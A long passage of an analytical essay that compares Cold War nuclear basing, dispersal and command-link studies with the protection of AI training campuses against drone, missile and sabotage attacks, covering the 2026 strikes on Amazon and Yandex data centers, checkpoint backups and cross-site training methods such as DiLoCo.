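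Amazon acknowledged in its September notice to customers that the damage had spread across several availability zones (AZs) and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) links that statement to Bahrain, where customers without a copy outside the country could lose their data even if they had stored it in several zones.

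Yandex had practiced for a smaller loss by regularly shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the others. After the third strike, its cloud platform went into emergency mode, which the telecoms analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

Planning for several losses at once is expensive. The table below gives costs for a hypothetical AI project that needs one gigawatt of working capacity and divides it equally among six sites, based on the earlier figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

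| Sites the project can lose at once | Total capacity it must build | Cost of the spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 GW | $7.6 billion |
| Two | 1.5 GW | $19 billion |
| Three | 2 GW | $38 billion |

A project that prepared to lose one site but lost three would have 60 percent of the capacity it needed. AI training could continue more slowly at that capacity if the remaining sites could work together, but a payment service would have to turn customers away.

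Backing up data costs much less than keeping spare chips. Yandex customers who used the company's backup tools lost nothing, and Yandex now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines. An AI developer can protect a checkpoint in the same way. A checkpoint takes up roughly 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a trillion-parameter model needs about 14 terabytes, a tiny fraction of what Yandex lost. A developer that keeps recent copies far away should lose little of its progress in an attack, but finding chips to continue the run would be harder.

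A backup site should also face different enemies from the main one. Yandex advised its customers to rent capacity from three Russian competitors, including VK. Drones then attacked a VK data center near St. Petersburg. Separate owners, buildings and power supplies did not remove the shared risk, because both companies were in a country at war. Amazon's customers, by contrast, could move to regions outside the Gulf.

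Yandex is spreading its cloud across a growing number of new sites in the Russian regions. It has kept their locations secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy may work better for these sites than for a large training campus.

### The revised Emirati plans

The most ambitious response so far is in the United Arab Emirates, where the AI company G42 is building a five-gigawatt project with American partners. The project was planned as a single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi but will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report citing six people familiar with the matter. Officials were also considering putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding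 military data, inside mountains. Other likely measures included blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors against drones and missiles, and electronic jamming.

None of this was final in September. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a new master plan or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. The first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead at its original site with some added protection against air attack. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

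The original site had two weaknesses that missile planners would have recognized. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Its location was also supposed to be private, yet in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

### What each measure buys

Thicker walls and roofs are most effective against small drones, which carry limited explosive charges. They would also help contain fires, as would stronger barriers between halls. Kaluga lost several modules while Sasovo and Vladimir shut down entirely, which may mean that dividing a site into sections limits the damage. The comparison is weak, though, because the drones that reached each site may have differed in number and size.

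Hardening can be expensive without changing a site's total cost very much. If it raised the cost of land, buildings and utility works by half, from $12 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt, the whole site would cost 16 percent more. This is only an illustration, and tunneling into a mountain could cost far more. It could also delay the opening, which might matter more than the money to a company in a close race.

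Burying a data center protects it better than concrete does. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. But suitable ground may be in the wrong place. The Emirates' mountains, for example, are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

A compact campus is also cheaper to defend against air attack. If a basic air defense system costs $1 billion, it would add less than 3 percent to the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. Splitting the campus into ten sites, each with its own system, would raise the cost of air defense to $10 billion, or 26 percent of the cost of the campus. The Emirati plan has this problem because it combines dispersal with air defense, although a small country can cover several sites with one network more easily than a large one can.

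Large numbers of cheap drones can also exhaust an air defense system. If an interceptor costs $1 million and a drone costs $50,000, stopping 1,000 drones costs the defender $1 billion and the attacker $50 million. Jamming is therefore worth including because it can work against many drones without using up an interceptor on each one, though it does little against a drone that steers itself without radio signals.

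Spare equipment shortens an outage but does not prevent the damage. Power and cooling equipment is sensible to stockpile because it is cheaper than chips and a single stock can serve whichever site needs it. Stockpiling chips is harder to justify because they would lose value in storage.

Distance protects a data center only if it exceeds the range of the enemy's weapons. Ukrainian drones have reached Vladimir, more than 100 miles east of Moscow. In the Gulf, the risk may last as long as Iran remains hostile. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably promise their Gulf customers that the disruption won't recur, and insuring such sites now costs more.

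### A silo can close its lid

A silo protects one missile, which needs little power and gives off little heat until launch, so engineers could seal it behind a heavy lid. A data center runs continuously and turns almost all its electricity into heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the chips produce it.

Sealing off a large site is impractical because of the heat it produces. In one day, a one-gigawatt site produces enough heat to warm about 500,000 cubic meters of water, or roughly 200 Olympic swimming pools, by 40°C. A buried site could store some cold water for an emergency, but to keep training it would need cooling equipment that releases heat at the surface.

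Power creates a similar dependence. A diesel generator produces roughly four kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter of fuel, so running a gigawatt site for a day would take about six million liters, or some 200 tanker loads. Generators can cover a short outage, but a long one would require constant deliveries. An on-site power station removes the dependence on the grid but usually needs its own fuel supply. Vogt and Kollars note that the campus proposed for rural Utah would have a nine-gigawatt station and a dedicated gas pipeline. The site also needs fiber connections to the outside world.

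A protected hall can therefore lose service without being damaged. Protecting it may still be worthwhile, because the chips can be the hardest part of the site to replace. If they survive, the owner can repair the outside connections and restart, or move the chips elsewhere, as Yandex did with its supercomputers. A realistic aim for a buried data center is to resume training within weeks instead of waiting many months for new equipment.

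### Campuses deep inside the United States or China

The 2026 strikes are only partial evidence of what an attack by one great power on another would look like. The Gulf sites were close to Iran, and the Yandex sites were within reach of drones launched from a neighboring country. Vogt and Kollars argue that locating data centers inside the United States or China protects them from all but "the most aggressive strategic attacks". Besides risking retaliation, an open attack on a campus in Texas would need long-range missiles, bombers or submarines.

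Location gives much less protection against sabotage and cyberattacks, which Vogt and Kollars also tell defense planners to consider. Guards, background checks and secure software may matter more than thick concrete for these threats.

The targets differ too. The Amazon and Yandex sites ran services that many people needed constantly, so even a short outage did immediate harm. A training campus can stop for a week without cutting people off from services like banking, and its owner can resume from a checkpoint. But a cloud customer needs only a small amount of capacity in another region, while a developer that loses a gigawatt campus needs a comparable block of chips, which few companies have to spare. An attack on a training campus might therefore cause less disruption at first but delay the owner's work for longer.

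The Council on Foreign Relations article lists size among the features that make data centers vulnerable, along with fixed locations and tightly connected systems. A very large campus is hard to defend at every point, but its size also means that a few drones could damage only a small part of it, unless they disrupted a system that the halls share. Separate power and cooling for each group of halls would limit that risk.

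A great power would also have much heavier weapons than the drones of 2026. Walls that stop a small drone might fail against a cruise missile carrying half a ton of explosive, and a deeper site would encourage an enemy to develop weapons designed to penetrate it, as superhard silos would have done. Anyone generalizing from the strikes on Amazon and Yandex would therefore probably overestimate how easily an enemy could reach a campus in the American or Chinese interior, and underestimate the damage it could do if it accepted the risk of a major war.

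## Mobile missiles, dispersed bombers and what can move in an AI project

Concrete and interceptors protect a fixed target, whereas a bomber can leave before the attack arrives. The Air Force spent much of the 1950s working out how to get its bombers away in time, and it later tried to make its missiles mobile too. In an AI project, staff can move the checkpoint in minutes but can hardly move the chips at all.

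### Getting bombers off their bases

In the early 1950s the United States relied on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to deter a Soviet attack. Plans for 1956 called for about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 miles from SAC's nearest home base. The Air Force therefore planned to move nearly all its B-47s overseas once a war began.

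In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, a study for the Air Force by the research organization RAND, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) argued that basing bombers overseas would put them within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. A single 40-kiloton bomb would destroy or badly damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft, people and supplies exposed on most bases, and crews overseas would have too little warning to take off. They preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and use the overseas bases only for refueling. A bomber would then spend two or three hours on the ground near Soviet territory, and irregular visits, feints and dummy B-47s would make it hard for the Soviets to catch it there. Refueling only in the air would have avoided the need for overseas bases but more than tripled the cost of a bombing campaign.

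Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a surprise attack with 120 bombs would destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States. Adequate warning would reduce the loss to under 20 percent. They compared evacuation on warning with spreading the bombers permanently over more bases, and found that permanent dispersal worked only if the Soviets had few bombs to spare, since the Soviets could otherwise offset a doubling of bases by doubling the number of bombs. Evacuation held up much better against a larger attack, because the extra bombs would not destroy aircraft that had already left.

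Permanent dispersal was not especially expensive, though. RAND's *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952) estimated that setting up a wing of 30 B-36 heavy bombers would cost $287 million at one base and $344 million, or 20 percent more, at three bases about 20 miles apart. With three bases, one bomb could destroy only a third of the wing. The aircraft cost $121 million in either case, just as splitting an AI project among several sites leaves the cost of its chips unchanged. But the dispersed wing would need 37 percent more people, because each squadron had to be able to fight alone, with its own maintenance crews, intelligence files and target maps. An AI site meant to take over a training run would need its own engineers and tools for the same reason.

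A bomber that escaped its base could still be unable to fight. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) examined a hypothetical attack by 500 Soviet bombers in 1961. Distant radars would detect the attack more than four hours before the average bomber reached its target. Even so, if SAC responded no faster than it could in 1956, only 12 percent of its aircraft would take off ready for combat. Many others would escape but end up scattered among airfields without the crews, fuel or weapons they needed, where a second Soviet wave could strike them.

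The Air Force planned to increase SAC's home bases from 29 to 55 and keep a third of the bombers on ground alert, ready to take off at short notice. RAND thought this was not enough and also wanted better radar coverage and alternate airfields prepared in advance so that evacuated bombers could regroup and strike back. The whole program would cost about 5 percent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on SAC and its defense.

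Missiles then cut the time bombers had to escape. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the bomber defenses of the 1950s would be useless against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning. The Air Force came to depend on crews who could be airborne within minutes. Hobson cites an estimate that 65 to 87 percent of the bombers on alert would escape submarine-launched missiles that took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive. Bombers not on alert would probably still be on the ground when the missiles hit.

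In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases without warning. Its agents hid drones in wooden cabins on trucks, had unsuspecting drivers take them close to the bases, and launched 117 drones on the same day. The drones hit bombers parked in the open at Belaya, in Siberia, and Olenya, in the Arctic. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Russia had moved bombers to Olenya partly to get them out of range of earlier drone attacks, but distance did not protect them from drones launched nearby. The plan covered five bases and did most of its damage at two, so each additional base still gave the attackers another chance to fail.

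### The case for a small missile

Planners who wanted missiles to escape an attack had to move the launchers, because a launched missile can't turn back after a false alarm the way a bomber can.

The Scowcroft Commission, formally the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), thought that the United States had made its problem "virtually insoluble" by requiring one missile in one basing mode to meet every need. It proposed putting the MX in existing silos for the time being and, for the longer term, building a single-warhead missile that weighed about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. An attacker would gain nothing by destroying missiles that carried only one warhead each, and a missile that light could travel on a truck.

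The commission acknowledged that both countries had built large missiles partly because treaties limited launchers, which gave them an incentive to put more warheads on each one. Large missiles also saved money, since ten warheads on one missile need only one expensive guidance system. AI developers build large campuses for similar savings. But the commission thought that large missiles were too valuable as targets. For the same reason, it recommended research on smaller submarines, since each of the big new ones would carry around 200 warheads.

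Reagan accepted the plan for both missiles two weeks later. In a message published by the Reagan Library (1983), he approved engineering design of the small missile but said its later development would depend on "strategic and technical considerations".

A tractor would pull the launcher for the small missile, Midgetman, at an average of 45 kilometers an hour, on or off the road. On warning of an attack, the launcher would stop and settle against the ground so that the blast could not get underneath and its downward pressure would help hold the launcher in place. Sevin describes successful tests of one-fifth-scale models in a large conventional explosion. The launcher was meant to withstand 30 psi, compared with about 2 psi for a highway truck.

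The Air Force considered two ways of basing it. In the cheaper version, two launchers would wait beside each of 250 Minuteman silos and drive away on warning of an attack. In the other, the launchers would move at random over 10,000 square kilometers of government land in the Southwest.

By the summer of 1990, according to Hobson, the Soviet Union had deployed mobile ICBMs, with 200 single-warhead SS-25s on trucks and 27 ten-warhead SS-24s on nine trains. The trucks were kept in garages, usually nine to a garrison. Some trains also had garages at known locations, while others were apparently out on the rail network. The United States was still planning to put its 50 MX missiles on 25 trains at seven air bases. One train at each base would be ready to leave within about half an hour, but the others might need several hours.

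### How far a launcher can get

An attacker who knows where a launcher started, but not which way it went, has to blanket the whole area it could have reached. Let v be the launcher's speed, t the time it has been driving, and R the distance at which one warhead would destroy it. The launcher could be anywhere within a circle of radius v × t. Hobson assumed that the attacker would lay down explosions in a honeycomb pattern, which takes 0.289/R² warheads per square kilometer. For each starting point, then:

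warheads needed = 0.289 × π × (v × t)² / R²

Doubling the driving time quadruples the number of warheads the attacker needs, at least until the circles around neighboring garrisons overlap. Strengthening the launcher enough to halve R also quadruples the number.

A Midgetman mobile missile travels 0.75 kilometers a minute, and a half-megaton warhead would destroy it from up to 1.6 kilometers away. If the missiles have five minutes to disperse, the attacker needs about five warheads for each of the 250 garrisons, or 1,250 in total. About 250 of those would have been aimed at the neighboring Minuteman silos anyway. The other 1,000 would destroy around 425 of the 500 Midgetmen, for a "price to attack" of about 2.4 warheads per missile destroyed.

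The SS-25's truck was much weaker. The same warhead would destroy it at 7.1 kilometers, so a single explosion at its garrison could still destroy it after nine minutes of driving. The table gives Hobson's prices for forces of 500 warheads. The first figure for Midgetman beside silos also counts the Minuteman warheads that the attack would destroy.

| Basing mode | Price with little or no time to move | Price after moving |
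|---|---|---|
| MX trains in garrisons | 0.04 | 0.5 after one hour; 2.9 after four hours |
| SS-25 trucks in garages | 0.2 | 1.5 after 30 minutes; 4.8 after an hour |
| Midgetman beside silos | 0.6 | 2.4 after five minutes; 4.8 after ten |
| Midgetman moving at random on government land | 2.6 | 6.2 after ten minutes |
| Trains moving at random on a national rail network | 40 | Already dispersed |

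These times begin when the launcher starts to move. Hobson allowed another five minutes for the land-based launchers to receive the alarm, start up and prepare for the blast. Midgetman would then need about 15 minutes to reach a price of 3, the SS-25 about 50 minutes and the MX trains about four hours. A missile from a submarine off the American coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. One submarine could have hit each of the seven MX garrisons twice with 14 such missiles.

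Most missile trains at random locations would have survived without warning of an attack. A half-megaton explosion destroys trains along about 10 kilometers of track, and the main Soviet network was 160,000 kilometers long. If 1,500 warheads were fired at a network that size and 80 percent of them worked, they would cover 7.5 percent of the track. They would destroy about 37 of the 500 missile warheads hidden there, so the attacker would use about 40 warheads for each one destroyed.

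Garrisons also weakened one argument the President's Commission on Strategic Forces had made for keeping the MX in silos, that bombers and silos protected each other. Soviet submarines could hit the bomber bases quickly, but only the slower ICBMs were accurate enough to destroy silos, so an attack on one would give warning of an attack on the other. Trains and trucks in garrisons were soft targets like parked bombers, and the same submarines could hit all of them at once. An AI developer with several sites could make a similar mistake if every site relied on the same few minutes of warning.

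### What happens when the attacker can see

Hobson estimated that an attacker who could not find roaming MX trains would have to use 40 warheads for each warhead destroyed. A train would have carried 20 warheads, and two attacking warheads would almost certainly destroy it once its position was known, so the ratio would then fall to about 0.1. Hobson therefore considered such trains stable in a crisis but likely to set off a race to build systems that could find them.

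Surveillance has improved much since 1991. Radar satellites can record images at night and through cloud, and constellations of small satellites pass overhead much more often. But seeing a missile truck once is not enough to target it, because it can keep driving while the attacking missile is in flight. Suppose an attacker launches an ICBM at the moment it spots a moving SS-25. During a 30-minute flight, the truck could drive 22.5 kilometers in any direction, and by Hobson's formula the attacker would need nine warheads to cover that circle. If the flight took ten minutes, one warhead would be enough. Against a Midgetman, the attacker would need 180 warheads for a 30-minute flight and 20 for a ten-minute flight.

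A train has fewer places to go than a truck. In 30 minutes it could travel 25 kilometers in either direction, so five warheads could cover the track and would destroy an average of 16 of the 20 warheads on board. The attacker would use about 0.3 warheads for each one destroyed, even after seeing the train only once. Better surveillance therefore threatens trains more than trucks, and hardened launchers that can leave the road should survive best. Russia and China still rely on road-mobile ICBMs, so their planners evidently expect enough of them to survive.

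The United States never deployed a mobile ICBM, although it came close in the early 1960s, when the toymaker Lionel sold a model of a Minuteman train. Pomeroy (2006), in *Echoes That Never Were*, a history of the American programs, argues that fixed silos spread over a wide area competed successfully with mobile missiles even when the mobile missiles seemed about to enter service. Research on mobility repeatedly gave the Air Force reason to keep its silos.

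Cost was another obstacle. Sevin estimates that a survivable basing mode would probably cost two to three times as much as upgrading Minuteman. Hobson adds that the Air Force chose to keep the MX trains in garrisons because of the problems of running them among the public, a decision that removed most of the benefit of putting missiles on trains. The end of the Cold War then removed the urgency.

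The Soviet Union had more to lose from an attack on its silos, because it kept about 60 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, compared with 20 percent for the United States. It also had more empty land to move missiles around in. The United States could accept vulnerable silos because its submarines were already very hard to find. An AI developer with one large campus is closer to the Soviet position, but it has no equivalent of a mobile missile launcher for its chips.

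### Why chips are hard to move

A data center needs constant power and cooling, which makes it hard to seal. The same need makes it hard to move, because the chips can't run in transit.

Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt site would have 3,557 racks, each accounting for an average of 280 kilowatts of the site's power. If a truck could carry ten racks, moving them all would take 356 trucks. Each truck would hold $91 million of equipment. Its destination would need to supply 2.8 megawatts and remove the same amount of heat. Building such places in advance would be much like building the powered shells discussed earlier.

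Containers could still be useful for smaller jobs, or for rescuing chips after an attack. However, Yandex rescued its supercomputers after the strikes, so it did not have to move them before a missile arrived.

A ship could bring its own generators and use seawater for cooling. But the engines of the largest container ships produce only about 80 megawatts per ship, so a gigawatt would take more than a dozen ships of that size, with regular deliveries of fuel. At sea the ships would lose their fiber connections, and training across the fleet would depend on much slower radio or satellite links. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces rejected surface ships for missiles because they had weaknesses that submarines didn't and offered no overall advantage. A floating data center would have the same weaknesses and be a larger and hotter target.

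Orbit was among the thirty missile basing concepts that the Pentagon published in 1980. An orbital data center would need about three square kilometers of solar panels to produce a gigawatt, if the panels converted a quarter of the roughly 1.4 kilowatts of sunlight that reaches each square meter. The chips would also need very large radiators, since there is no air or water to carry away their heat. A satellite moves constantly, but it follows a predictable path that other countries can track. It would be out of reach of drones and cruise missiles, though not of anti-satellite weapons.

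### Moving the run instead

A checkpoint is far easier to move. Sending a 10-terabyte checkpoint (80,000 gigabits) over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An alert bomber needed roughly the same time to reach safety.

Unlike a bomber, a checkpoint can be in several places at once. If a developer sent a copy to a distant site every hour, each transfer would take less than 15 minutes, and the developer would lose at most about an hour and a quarter of completed work in an attack, even without warning. The main drawback is that each copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Encryption reduces that risk while the copy is in storage, but the backup site needs the keys to start training.

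The copy is useful only if the other site is ready to continue the run. The first requirement is free chips, which the developer must either keep in reserve or take away from users. Without them, the run could not continue, much as the evacuated bombers in RAND's study could escape in large numbers and still be unable to fight.

The backup site also needs compatible software. Training programs divide a model among chips according to the number of chips, their memory and the network connecting them. A site with a different layout needs the model divided differently, and chips from another manufacturer may need different versions of much of the code. Engineers can prepare for these differences, but they would have to test the software at the backup site before an emergency, because a program that starts correctly may still run slowly or produce slightly different results.

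Training data can take much longer to send than the checkpoint. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train), stored at four bytes each, is 60 terabytes and would take 80 minutes to send over the same link. Ten petabytes of images and video would take more than nine days. Storage is cheap compared with chips, so it makes sense to keep the data at both sites from the beginning.

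Another weakness is the small number of possible destinations. A Soviet missile train could be anywhere on 160,000 kilometers of track, but only a few campuses can host a gigawatt-scale training run that has to move. An attacker who could strike all of them would not need to know which one had the latest checkpoint. Moving the run therefore protects well against the loss of one site, but much less against a large, well-planned attack. More, smaller sites would help only if the run could be divided among them.

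### Acting on an uncertain warning

A developer with remote checkpoints and a ready backup site needs warning of an attack less than Strategic Air Command (SAC) did. Warning would still let it free chips for the training run and start the backup site before the first site was hit, which might save hours or days. The developer would have to decide how good a warning must be before acting on it.

RAND thought that intelligence analysts, if asked in advance whether the Soviets were going to attack, could at best answer "Perhaps." Signs of preparation could mean an attack, an exercise, or a defensive response to something the Americans had done. The Soviets could also train so often that a real attack would look routine. RAND therefore recommended that SAC grade its responses, taking cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence and saving the costly ones for stronger evidence.

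An AI developer could do the same. On a weak warning, it could copy checkpoints more often and check that the backup site was working. On a stronger one, it could stop low-priority work at the backup site before interrupting any paying users. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted radar data to trigger SAC's evacuation automatically, with the threshold set low enough that SAC would evacuate two or three times a year and get practice. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt site, each day of lost work would cost about $23 million. Three such days a year would cost about $70 million, less than 1 percent of the annual total, so a developer could afford many false alarms.

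Its rivals might find the alarms harder to tolerate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, SAC sent more than 180 B-47s to about 30 civilian and military airfields. This made the bombers harder to destroy, but Soviet observers had to consider that SAC might be preparing to attack. Hobson had the same worry about mobile missiles, whose crews would have to leave their garrisons in full view during a crisis. The Soviets would also have had a reason to strike the MX trains before they left.

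A sudden move by an AI project could be just as ambiguous. If a company cut off users and gave another gigawatt to training, a rival could not easily tell whether the company was protecting the training run or hurrying to finish it. Under the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a rival that planned to stop the project by sabotage would have less time than it thought, and might act early, before the run moved to a site it could not disrupt.

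Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended separating Strategic Air Command's evacuation plan from its plan for deploying bombers to attack. They wanted to save the bombers quickly, but the separation could also have made an evacuation look less threatening. For an AI developer, the least noticeable precaution is to send checkpoints and data to other sites throughout a training run, so that nothing visible changes in a crisis. The developer could go further and move training between campuses on an ordinary schedule, much as Midgetman missile launchers would have moved around the Southwest in peacetime. It would then have practiced the switch many times, and a rival would have less reason to see the next one as significant.

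## Command links to missiles and network links between training sites

Dispersed missiles and dispersed training sites both depend on communication links, but with almost opposite requirements. A launch order contains very little data but has to get through even under heavy attack. A training run split across sites may need to send terabytes continuously, but it can usually survive a day's interruption.

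### A short order that has to arrive

The American military sends nuclear orders as emergency action messages, which are short, coded and in a fixed format. *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, the chapter on command in OTA's MX study, explains that a message of only 20 bits has more than a million possible forms, enough to identify any of a large number of prepared attack plans. A teletype line running at 300 bits per second could send it in less than a tenth of a second.

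Crews also had to authenticate the order, or confirm that it came from someone entitled to give it. The study's *Acronyms and Glossary* defines a force's responsiveness as the time it takes to receive, authenticate and carry out an order.

Other messages needed better links. To order an attack outside the prepared plans, commanders would have had to send the missiles new target coordinates, reentry angles, timings and fuse settings. They would also have wanted status reports from the missiles to know which had survived.

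A reply could give away a missile's position. This problem was hardest for submarines, because seawater absorbs all but the lowest radio frequencies. Those frequencies carry little data, though enough for a launch order. To receive more, or to reply, a submarine had to put an antenna above the surface, and a broadcast on the wrong frequency could reveal its position.

### One crew for ten missiles

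The Air Force spread its 1,000 Minuteman silos over a wide area but controlled them from only 100 underground launch control centers, each responsible for ten missiles. At two warheads per target, attacking the silos would take 2,000 warheads and attacking the centers would take 200. The smaller attack would leave the missiles intact but might leave nobody able to fire them.

The Department of Defense wrote that its search for a new basing mode first became pressing when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-9, a missile that the department believed was meant to destroy these centers. US war plans also marked nuclear command centers for rapid destruction, as "time urgent" targets, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents.

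The Air Force responded by equipping aircraft as airborne launch control centers, whose crews could fire Minuteman missiles if the underground centers were destroyed. An enemy can't easily target a moving aircraft from thousands of miles away. The 54 older Titan missiles had never depended on shared control centers, since each had its own launch crew at the silo, but that took ten times as many crews per missile.

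Satellite navigation could have created another shared weakness. Mobile missiles might have used it to correct their course after launch, but the Department of Defense expected that an enemy might attack the satellites first. Every missile that relied on them would then have become much less accurate, wherever it was hidden. The department preferred missiles that needed no outside information.

### Links for 4,600 shelters

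In peacetime, a network of buried fiber-optic cable would have connected each MX shelter to a control center and to other shelters. Each cable would have had one line for each direction and a spare, with each line carrying up to 48,000 bits per second. The missile needed several minutes to emerge from its shelter and stand upright, so the cable would hardly have delayed a launch. To hide which shelters held missiles, missiles and simulators would have sent encrypted status messages in the same format.

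OTA did not assume the cables would work after an attack. Explosions could destroy them or their switching stations, and so could an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends toward the ground. One explosion 190 miles up could expose almost the whole United States to an electric field of at least 25,000 volts per meter. Power lines and antennas would pick up the energy and carry it into connected equipment. Spacing the shelters apart would not protect the equipment, because the pulse would reach all of them at once. Engineers could only seal and shield the equipment, then test it carefully.

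The Air Force therefore planned to keep one airborne launch control center in flight at all times and a second ready on a runway. The aircraft would send orders to the shelters by radio. The missiles would reply through buried antennas at the shelters, each with an effective power of only about two watts. Surviving missiles would repeat one another's reports simultaneously so that the combined signal could reach an aircraft 50 to 100 miles away. Because only occupied shelters would broadcast, the signals might have revealed where the missiles were, but OTA thought the signals' range was too short for the Soviets to trace.

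The missiles could also use this radio to reassign the targets of any that were lost. Each attack plan divided its targets into 200 sets in order of priority, one for each missile. If missile 1 did not report, missile 200 would take over its targets. Missile 199 would do the same for missile 2, and so on. The most important targets would stay covered without a headquarters drawing up a new plan.

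The aircraft could stay up for only about 14 hours. After that it would have needed a usable airfield within 50 to 100 miles of the shelters, and the Soviets had every reason to destroy such airfields. OTA suggested several remedies, including a satellite terminal at each shelter. At about $100,000 each, the terminals would have cost some $500 million, or 1.5 percent of the $33 billion projected for the whole system.

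Missile defense would have made command harder. The LoAD interceptors would have had to break out through the shelter roofs within minutes of a warning, and commanders would have had to send a separate order releasing the interceptors' nuclear warheads. An accidental breakout in peacetime would have wrecked their shelters. OTA could not say whether the links and procedures would work fast enough.

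Still, OTA found that command was not a major cost for any basing mode except launch under attack, the policy of firing missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. Under that policy, the missiles' survival would have depended entirely on warning sensors and communications. OTA saw no clear reason to choose among the other basing modes based on their command links.

OTA was judging designs on paper and assumed enough money and effort. It conceded that no system was likely to survive every kind of attack. The public record may also be incomplete. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote another study for OTA on command problems and launch on warning, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive has not been able to find a copy.

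### Two terabytes every ten seconds

The simplest way to split a training run is data parallelism, in which every site holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each site processes a different batch of data and computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its performance on that batch. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same change. In the standard synchronous version, no site can start the next step until the average is ready, so one slow link delays every chip in the run.

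Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each gradient value takes two bytes. A site must then send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the link needs to carry 1.6 terabits per second before overheads.

In a common method for averaging gradients among many sites, called a ring, each site sends roughly twice the gradient's size in data. The chips may also have to wait during the exchange. To keep that wait to 5 percent of a ten-second step, the link would have to move the two terabytes in half a second, or 32 terabits per second.

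A single exchange between training sites is 800 billion times as long as a 20-bit launch order. One line in the MX cables would have needed more than ten years to carry that exchange.

The distance between training sites matters much less than the capacity of the links between them. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers in five milliseconds. A developer can spread sites across a large country without adding much delay if the links have enough capacity.

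### Building bigger links

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical synchronous run that would use ten gigawatts at 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites would have to finish exchanging data within a quarter of a second. That would require 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

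The network would still cost only about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, even without counting the chips. As with the MX, the links are cheap compared with what they connect. Getting permission to lay cable across many states could be harder than getting the money.

Companies have already trained across sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft is building a dedicated network to train models across its AI data centers in different regions.

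Suppliers now sell this as a product. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) describes networking equipment for joining distant data centers into one training system. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber began offering customers a single cluster made up of two data centers 83 kilometers apart. Twelve dedicated strands of fiber connect the sites. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement from the project's storage supplier, puts the capacity at 136 terabits per second and the round trip at 0.9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in fiber. At full speed, this link could move the two terabytes in about an eighth of a second.

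Developers designed most of these projects to get around shortages of power and land, and protection from attack is at best a side effect. Epoch AI expected developers to keep preferring single campuses as long as they could find enough power for them. Even sites 83 kilometers apart may share a regional power grid and lie within reach of the same attack.

### Exchanging results less often

Developers can instead reduce the amount of data that the sites exchange. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

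1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, H, using its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything the site has learned in those H steps.
4. The sites average their differences and use the result to update the shared model. The update also takes account of the direction of earlier updates, a technique called momentum.
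5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and starts again.

If θ stands for the parameters and there are M sites, step 3 and the averaging in step 4 amount to:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (θ at the start − θ at that site after H steps)

The shared model then moves by an amount based on Δ. Douillard and colleagues found that eight workers could match ordinary synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. In the trillion-parameter example, exchanging results once every 100 steps cuts the average data rate from 1.6 terabits per second to 16 gigabits per second.

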